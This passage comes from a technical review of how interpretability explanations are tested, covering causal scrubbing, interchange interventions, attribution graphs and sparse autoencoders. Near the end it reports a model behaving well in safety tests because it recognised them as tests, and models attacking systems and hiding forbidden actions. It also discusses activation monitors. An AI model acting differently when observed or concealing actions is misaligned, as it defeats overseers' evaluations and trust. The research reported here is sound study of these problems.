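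Suppose we wrongly hypothesize that A checks for digits greater than 5. Scrubbing can then replace a first digit of 4 with a 2, which changes A's output. If the digits are evenly distributed from 0 to 9, accuracy falls from 100% to 89%. Shuffled answers would give 73%, so the hypothesis recovers about 60% of the gap between 73% and 100%. An ordinary faithfulness test would ablate C and give a score of 100% under either hypothesis, because the circuit contains the same three components in both cases.

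Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The hypothesis was that three heads pass important information to the output. Adding an account of how two of them work gave a score of 88%, adding an account of the third instead gave 84%, and adding both accounts gave 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements and so have more ways to fail. On induction in a two-layer model, the standard simple explanation recovered only 35%. After the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other paths, the figure rose to 86%.

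Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later scrubbed it too. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference with all MLPs left available, and 22% when he also restricted the paths through the MLPs. He attributes the gap from 87% to resampling, which does more damage than mean ablation here, and to the fact that scrubbing tests paths instead of whole nodes. In both experiments, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the mean. He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior, but that many other paths matter.

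Variengien gave the circuit's paths the original prompt and used different names only on the other paths. His figures are a stricter measure of sufficiency, but they do not test the repetition rule, because he did not replace activations inside the circuit with those from prompts that were equivalent under the algorithm.

Partial scores are also hard to interpret. One of the method's developers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what such percentages meant. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks many small details, or that it is basically wrong.

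### How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset. On IOI prompts, "the repeated name" and "the most recent name" are always the same. If two hypotheses differ only in which of these a component represents, they allow the same replacements and get the same score.

Redwood Research describes two other ways a hypothesis can look better than it should. It can omit components that work against the right answer, which also inflates faithfulness scores. It can also separate activations that normally vary together. If two components add similar errors to the output, sampling them from different inputs makes their errors less likely to coincide, which improves performance. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, which should expose important omissions.

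*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on small computations whose workings are known. In one, a program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers compared 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct one had no error, and the error grew as the hypotheses got more of the steps wrong. But in other cases, false hypotheses passed because their errors canceled out.

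For example, suppose a program adds the numbers in a list but always returns a total that is 2 too high. The last number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, scrubbing replaces it with a randomly drawn value. In the table, s is the sum of the other numbers.

| Last number | Replacement | Right answer | Scrubbed output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
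| +1 | +1 | s + 1 | s + 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | s + 1 | s + 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | s − 1 | s + 3 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | s − 1 | s + 1 | 2 |

The average error is 2, the same as before scrubbing, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each input, which would show the errors of 0 and 4. Squared error would also detect the problem, since its average rises from 4 to 6. This cancellation can happen only when the model makes mistakes, because replacements cannot improve a perfect score.

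A hypothesis can also pass because it is too vague. If its only node is "this part of the network sorts the list", it passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that scrubbing can distinguish the two if the hypothesis gives quicksort's steps as separate nodes. For IOI, a hypothesis with the single node "the right name" would score well without explaining how the model finds that name. A high score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the hypothesis is specific enough that it could have failed.

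### Changing the answer on purpose

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. An interchange intervention can test whether the answer changes as an algorithm predicts. Interchange interventions are the standard test in causal abstraction, the framework for matching networks to algorithms.

Suppose a proposed algorithm for two-digit addition sums the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and uses another variable to record whether to carry a one. The base prompt is "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which requires a carry, and the source prompt is "The sum of 18 and 11 is", which does not. Replacing the base prompt's carry variable with the source prompt's changes the algorithm's answer from 91 to 81. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the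 base run. The intervention succeeds if the network also answers 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the same swap:

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, h from s) = A(b, v from s)

N is the network, A is the algorithm, b and s are the base and source prompts, v is the algorithm's variable, and h is the part of the hidden state matched to v.

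That part need not be a set of neurons, because a variable can be spread across many of them. So researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then apply the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search usually restricts φ to rotations and trains it to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. A high IIA may therefore reflect what φ has learned as well as what the network does.

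### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
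- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- **Matching order.** The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- **Competence.** The network solves the task.

The first two assumptions mean that a hidden state identifies its input exactly. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, even if the network itself never computes the variable.

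The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover most untrained networks. Evidence about those comes from experiments. In one, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to report whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the checks happen earlier. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the checks happen. IIA with these maps also exceeded 80% in a network with random weights.

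The researchers then used IOI prompts with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, the most flexible map had near-perfect IIA at every step tested. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

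The maps could not fit every algorithm. One that stores the whole first vector stayed near 50% IIA with every type of map, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small. On IOI, IIA was low when the test prompts used names absent from training. The maps seem to have memorized facts about particular names, so testing on new names is a simple and useful safeguard. But it cannot replace a randomized network as a control, because some maps did generalize to new inputs.

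The usual reply is to restrict the permitted maps. Sutter and colleagues consider linear maps reasonable when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, since some networks seem to store information nonlinearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter and permits only linear maps that never make a vector longer.

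Linearity alone is not enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed. A linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the prompts and one that changes the output. Suppose that in some layer a coordinate p is +1 when an addition needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, q, is normally 0, and raising it above 1 adds 10 to the answer. Define a map with coordinates u = p and w = q − p, then swap u from a prompt with a carry into one without:

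1. The base prompt has p = −1 and q = 0, so u = −1 and w = 1.
2. The swap changes u to +1 and leaves w at 1.
3. Converting back gives p = 1 and q = w + u = 2.
4. Since q is now above 1, the answer rises by 10, as the algorithm predicts.

The map created a connection between p and q that the network does not have. Makelov and colleagues' illusory directions work in a similar way, but here neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant in normal use.

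The researchers found such a feature in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations had failed to locate a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded. Removing those two dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. Other layers could have compensated for the removal, so this does not prove that the model never uses the dimensions. But the same kind of map could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which ordinary addition never requires. In Pythia-1B, this kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural.

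Rotations are safer but not immune, since a similar result provably holds for them under stricter conditions. Plotting the two coordinates is another check. In the spurious cases, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output, whereas the two directions lined up for subject-verb agreement in number.

### Judging an explanation by what it can do

If no single score can establish that an explanation is right, researchers can test the explanation by using it to predict something new. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a network should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". It recommends choosing a proxy task that gives objective feedback and tracks progress toward a larger goal. The task can be a practical problem, such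 as discovering a goal that other researchers have trained into a model, or a falsifiable prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior.

The DoubleIO prompts, in which both names occur twice, are a test of this kind. The repetition rule makes no prediction for these prompts, while the recency rule still predicts "Mary", which matches GPT-2 small's output. But the recency rule does not explain why the model's preference is weaker than on the original prompts. Neither rule fully describes the model, and the original faithfulness score could not have shown this.

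Success on a practical task is weaker evidence for an explanation than a correct prediction that rival explanations would get wrong. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. The intervention was useful even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete. The spurious carry feature also gives control over a model's answers, even though it explains poorly how the model adds.

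A method can also do well on a proxy task by exploiting the benchmark's quirks, as a lie detector would if it caught only explicit admissions of lying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can still produce false discoveries if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty.

Judging research by its uses can also lead researchers to abandon good explanations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that researchers then keep the methods that beat simpler baselines, whether or not those methods produce understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. An explanation may be correct long before anyone finds a practical use for it, so failure on a practical task is weak evidence against it. A failed prediction is much stronger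 evidence, provided the explanation clearly implied that prediction.

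## Do circuits built from learned features avoid these problems?

Attention heads and MLP layers are awkward units for an explanation because most of them serve several functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, circuits for six tasks shared 17 components. Researchers therefore began to build circuits from smaller units, hoping that each would have a single meaning.

Many individual MLP neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them hard to interpret as components of a circuit. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but they interfere little if only a few concepts are active at once.

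A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that tries to recover the directions. It approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, and each z is how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps nearly all the z values at zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation.

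### From transcoder to attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from transcoder features at Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain one output on one prompt, they proceed as follows:

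1. Replace every MLP layer with transcoder features. The result is the replacement model.
2. Add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values in the original run.
3. Calculate an edge from each active feature to each later one by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight between them.
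4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones into "supernodes".
6. Change features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are features, input tokens, possible outputs, and error nodes, which hold the differences added back in step 2. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows features for the last three words activating features that promote their initials, which support "DAG".

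### How much the error nodes carry

Without the corrections in step 2, the replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest cases.

With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly, because the error nodes would contain the MLPs' entire output. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show what produced them.

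Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores to measure how much of the graph the features account for. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the input tokens to the output entirely through features. Suppose 80% of the output's input comes from one feature, 80% of that feature's input comes from a token, and errors supply the rest. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

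A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features has a reported completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness is nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score drops to 0.37. Paths through the per-layer version are longer, so influence can be lost to errors at more points.

Pruning the graph leaves out more. For another acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 would have given 0.87. The diagrams shown to readers are simplified further. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these are sufficient, because the diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

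### The same output by another route

A replacement model can also produce the right output in a different way from the original. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into features in layer 1. This graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model's mechanism if that model does strengthen the signal layer by layer.

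Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLPs better but matched the effects of these changes slightly less well, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

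Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap, because the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. According to these preliminary results, features for harm and refusal interacted to turn attention away from the right option, and suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A graph with fixed attention patterns would miss that interaction. In July 2025, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a way to add such interactions to the graphs.

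The gap also affects which known circuits make a fair test. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and chose the Greater-Than task because its circuit relies heavily on MLPs. IOI would be a much harder case because its published circuit consists of attention heads.

### What the intervention checks support

The intervention results are the best evidence for attribution graphs, because they come from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence the graph predicted. The graph is therefore a good guide to which effects are large, though individual edges can still be wrong.

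They also tested specific explanations. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as expected if the model adds 9 to 9 in the last place and keeps the tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results supported the separation into pathways better than the detailed account of the arithmetic.

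Two choices make these checks easier to pass. In the acronym experiment, for each intervention, the researchers picked the range of layers that suppressed the output most. They also held attention patterns fixed during interventions, so the checks, like the graphs, cannot detect effects that work by changing those patterns.

Grouping features also relies on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. One feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They included it because it was relevant on that prompt. This is defensible for a graph of one prompt, but the label would mislead anyone who read it as the feature's general meaning.

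In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies come from that quarter, so they do not show what a typical graph looks like.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Many researchers judge features partly by whether a language model can explain them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure against a null model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. Some versions had all their weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones, and others kept the trained embeddings. They also used Pythia's original weights from before training.

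To score a feature, Llama 3.1 70B reads passages in which the feature is active and writes an explanation. It is then given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts, from the explanation alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. The scores came close to chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. An untrained network can get a good score, though it seems to need consistent embeddings.

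Features in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. An explanation such as "active on the word *bank*" is easy to confirm, even though it describes the input and not anything the network has learned to compute.

The scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers in an earlier Anthropic study, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. They also mention that the SAE may correctly describe the little that a random network does, such as passing word identities along. The features would then be real, but the score would still not show that they reflect learned computation. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, and their result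 does not affect the evidence from interventions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. In some versions they froze the directions at random values, and in others they froze the weights that determine when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. They give these headline figures for SAEs trained on real activations:

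| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

What full training adds barely raises the benchmark scores. But the partly random SAEs still contain more learned structure than a random network, because training shaped the rest of each one. The soft-frozen version can also learn a good deal about directions. A vector that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it while staying within the limit.

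In a second experiment, the researchers built each 100-dimensional artificial activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common, so poor recovery is not inevitable. The task may also be harder than the real one, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the study's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had one for every 7 to 29.

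### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Even if a dictionary is good, a search through thousands of features will find some that match a task by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features, but is generated without reference to the task's labels. A classifier then receives the real features and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets a score:

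W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its knockoff|

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method keeps features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies:

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the permitted false discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the features kept. Enkhbayar set q to 0.1 and examined the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The method kept 129 features, so at most 11 can have scored −t or lower, since 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is 10.1%.

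The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation. This does not follow, because the method can reject a useful feature when another one carries the same information. Its limit on false positives is guaranteed only if the knockoffs imitate the features accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but most SAE activations are exactly zero and none are negative. The experiment used one random seed, so another draw of knockoffs might select somewhat different features.

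For circuits, a more basic limitation is that the knockoff test measures a feature's association with the labels. A feature for the word "terrible" could pass even if the model never uses the feature to judge a review, and perhaps even in a random network. Knockoffs can shorten the list of candidate features, but researchers still have to intervene on them to find out whether the model uses them.

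### Large weights that never help

Researchers would like to read a circuit from the weights between features, because those weights apply to every prompt. The direct weight between two features is the dot product of the direction one writes to in the residual stream and the direction the other reads from. But thousands of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and unrelated features end up with nonzero weights between them.

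In August 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* showed such connections in a one-layer transformer. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh this connection, and whenever it does affect the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature cannot be the cause.

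The researchers measured each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises without the weight, and is negative for a harmful one. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output, estimated as:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

The vector a lists how much the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability p. If one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3, their effectiveness is about 0.00045 and 0.026. The second weight is almost 60 times as effective, even though it adds less to the logit.

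Sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list for "IN" and put "E" second. But weight size is not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had large weights that were both sensible and helpful. Sorting by effectiveness also does not remove every harmful weight, though the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

The results are less encouraging for a complete description of the model. Writing out every direct weight turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but that leaves about 99 million weights to explain. The researchers suspect that progress will require better units rather than a better way to filter weights.

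Attribution graphs avoid much of this interference because they trace influence back from likely outputs and include only features that are active on the prompt. However, each graph describes only one prompt, so researchers have to establish separately whether the mechanism appears on others.

### Returning to neurons

Some researchers now argue that the field abandoned neurons too early. Circuits made of neurons need no replacement model, so they have no reconstruction error. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the broadest version of this case, as a working hypothesis. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, and that ordinary changes to the model's architecture made nearly all the neurons in its last layer interpretable.

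In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that neurons are a suitable basis for interpreting language models. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits by function. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

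AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The model was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fires from random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

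These results show that neurons are special only if they are better than the results for arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found apparent patterns for most random directions in BERT, so a convincing description is weak evidence by itself. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, and the margin over them is better evidence for neurons than the 95% figure.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

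These findings weaken the argument that single neurons are too tangled to interpret. But neurons still interfere with each other, since they also read from and write to a shared residual stream. A circuit of neurons also still depends on the prompts, the attribution method and the cut-off.

### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In December 2026, the team behind attribution graphs announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that over the past year the team had shifted toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

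Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what Anthropic needs now. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may no longer reveal what they are doing. This makes monitors that inspect internal activations more important. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. A partial explanation can be enough for investigating a single incident, provided it identifies the cause correctly.
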